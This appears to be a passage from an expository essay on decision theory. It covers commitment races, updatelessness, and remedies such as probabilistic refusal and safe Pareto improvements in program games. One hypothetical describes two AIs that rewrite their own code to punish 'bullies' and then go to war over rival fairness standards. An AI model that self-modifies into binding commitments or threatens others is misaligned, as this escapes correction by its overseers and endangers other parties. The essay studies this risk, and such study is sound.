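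MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, explores another solution. A rough, abstract version of the agent's choice could come before the box is filled, and the detailed physical choice could come afterward. The essay concludes that Pearl's diagrams aren't yet suited to this, because they don't properly handle a node that is a coarser version of another.

An agent also can't tell what to hold fixed just by knowing the order. Demski considers measuring logical time by proof length, so that results with shorter proofs come earlier. A predictor with stronger axioms may have a short proof of what the agent will do. The agent, using weaker axioms, places the predictor before herself and concludes that she can't influence the prediction, although she would do better if she acted as though she could.

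### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that these incentives can push agents to commit too soon. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

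"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about one another. An agent who keeps thinking about her opponents may discover that one of them has already committed, and she will then want to yield. She can avoid this by committing before she finds out. But if she commits early, she does so with little thought and may later regret it.

Updatelessness doesn't remove the problem. An updateless agent chooses her policy using her starting beliefs, so becoming updateless is, as Kokotajlo says, like making many commitments at once. If she starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the other driver will commit, her best policy in the game above is to throw away the wheel. Even if she could still steer, she would keep to this policy after learning that the other driver had committed, because she chose to follow it whatever she learned.

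Attempts to resist bullying can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose they must divide $100, and the first has no use for more than $60. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets 62.5% of its maximum, so the first receives $37.50 and the second $62.50. If the first will fight for its $50 and the second for its $62.50, they go to war because their claims total $112.50, and each believes it is defending itself.

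One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they all gain if everyone waits and learns more, but each gains by committing first. Another objection is that damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas a program might do so by changing its own code. He adds that reputation may restrain powerful programs less than it restrains people.

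Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he couldn't make that resolution binding.

### Proposed remedies

Yudkowsky suggests refusing unfair demands with a calculated probability. Suppose two players can divide $10 if they agree and otherwise get nothing. The first player considers $5 each fair, but the second has committed to demanding $6. If the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the second can expect slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by asking for more than his fair share. If he sincerely thinks that $6 is fair, they still reach agreement about five times in six.

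With this policy, she can expect only about $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by always accepting. The policy also depends on him considering her response before he makes his demand. He may have deliberately avoided thinking about it, for fear that he would then ask for less. Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, does not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning from this game to a general decision theory.

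If the danger comes from learning about the other side too early, an agent could refuse to model her opponents until she has chosen her own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, originally relied on this idea. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that resisting an opponent's influence is easy. The post now claims only that its method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

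Agents could also agree on a waiting period during which each may withdraw a commitment after seeing the others'. This would help two drivers who had each thrown away their steering wheel without knowing that the other had done the same. But they might then race to decide what to do when the period ended.

Conditional commitments are meant to avoid the race to commit first by making each side's demand depend on the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. The programs can renegotiate when their demands would otherwise lead to a bad result for both. The paper describes this setting as idealized, though contracts that run automatically on a blockchain already offer a limited version of it.

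Any such scheme has to keep the penalty for stubbornness high enough to discourage it. If the two drivers install a cushion that reduces the loss from a crash from 10 to 2, committing is worth 1 − 3*s* and waiting is still worth −*s*, so a driver should commit whenever *s* is below 0.5 instead of 0.1. Each crash would do less harm, but crashes might happen more often.

A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this difficulty. A change to a game is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would have played the original game. For example, two firms in a dispute can each insist or concede, and each will pay 1 in legal fees whatever they do. They agree to take the dispute to a free arbitrator instead, who will give them the same options and impose the same results without the legal fees. Every payoff rises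 by 1 and the incentives stay the same, so both firms gain if they play the new game as they would have played the old one.

This approach doesn't require anyone to predict who will insist. That matters because, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explains, many games have several equilibria, and there may be no reliable way to tell which one the players will reach, if any. The paper still assumes, among other things, that people play games with the same structure in corresponding ways. It studies commitments that the other players, or an outsider, can check afterwards from what happened in the game.

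*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) applies the idea to a version of Chicken with an added option to concede. The players first commit to act in the real game according to the result of a "token" game, whose moves have no effect of their own. If both go straight in the token game, they randomize in the real game between both going straight and both swerving. This sometimes avoids the crash but leaves enough risk for the token game to keep the structure of ordinary Chicken.

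Both players have to accept a binding agreement of this kind before they play, so it does not help a driver whose opponent has already thrown away his wheel. It also does not determine who gets the better outcome. Two stubborn agents would have as much reason as before to race for that advantage, although they would lose less if neither gave way.
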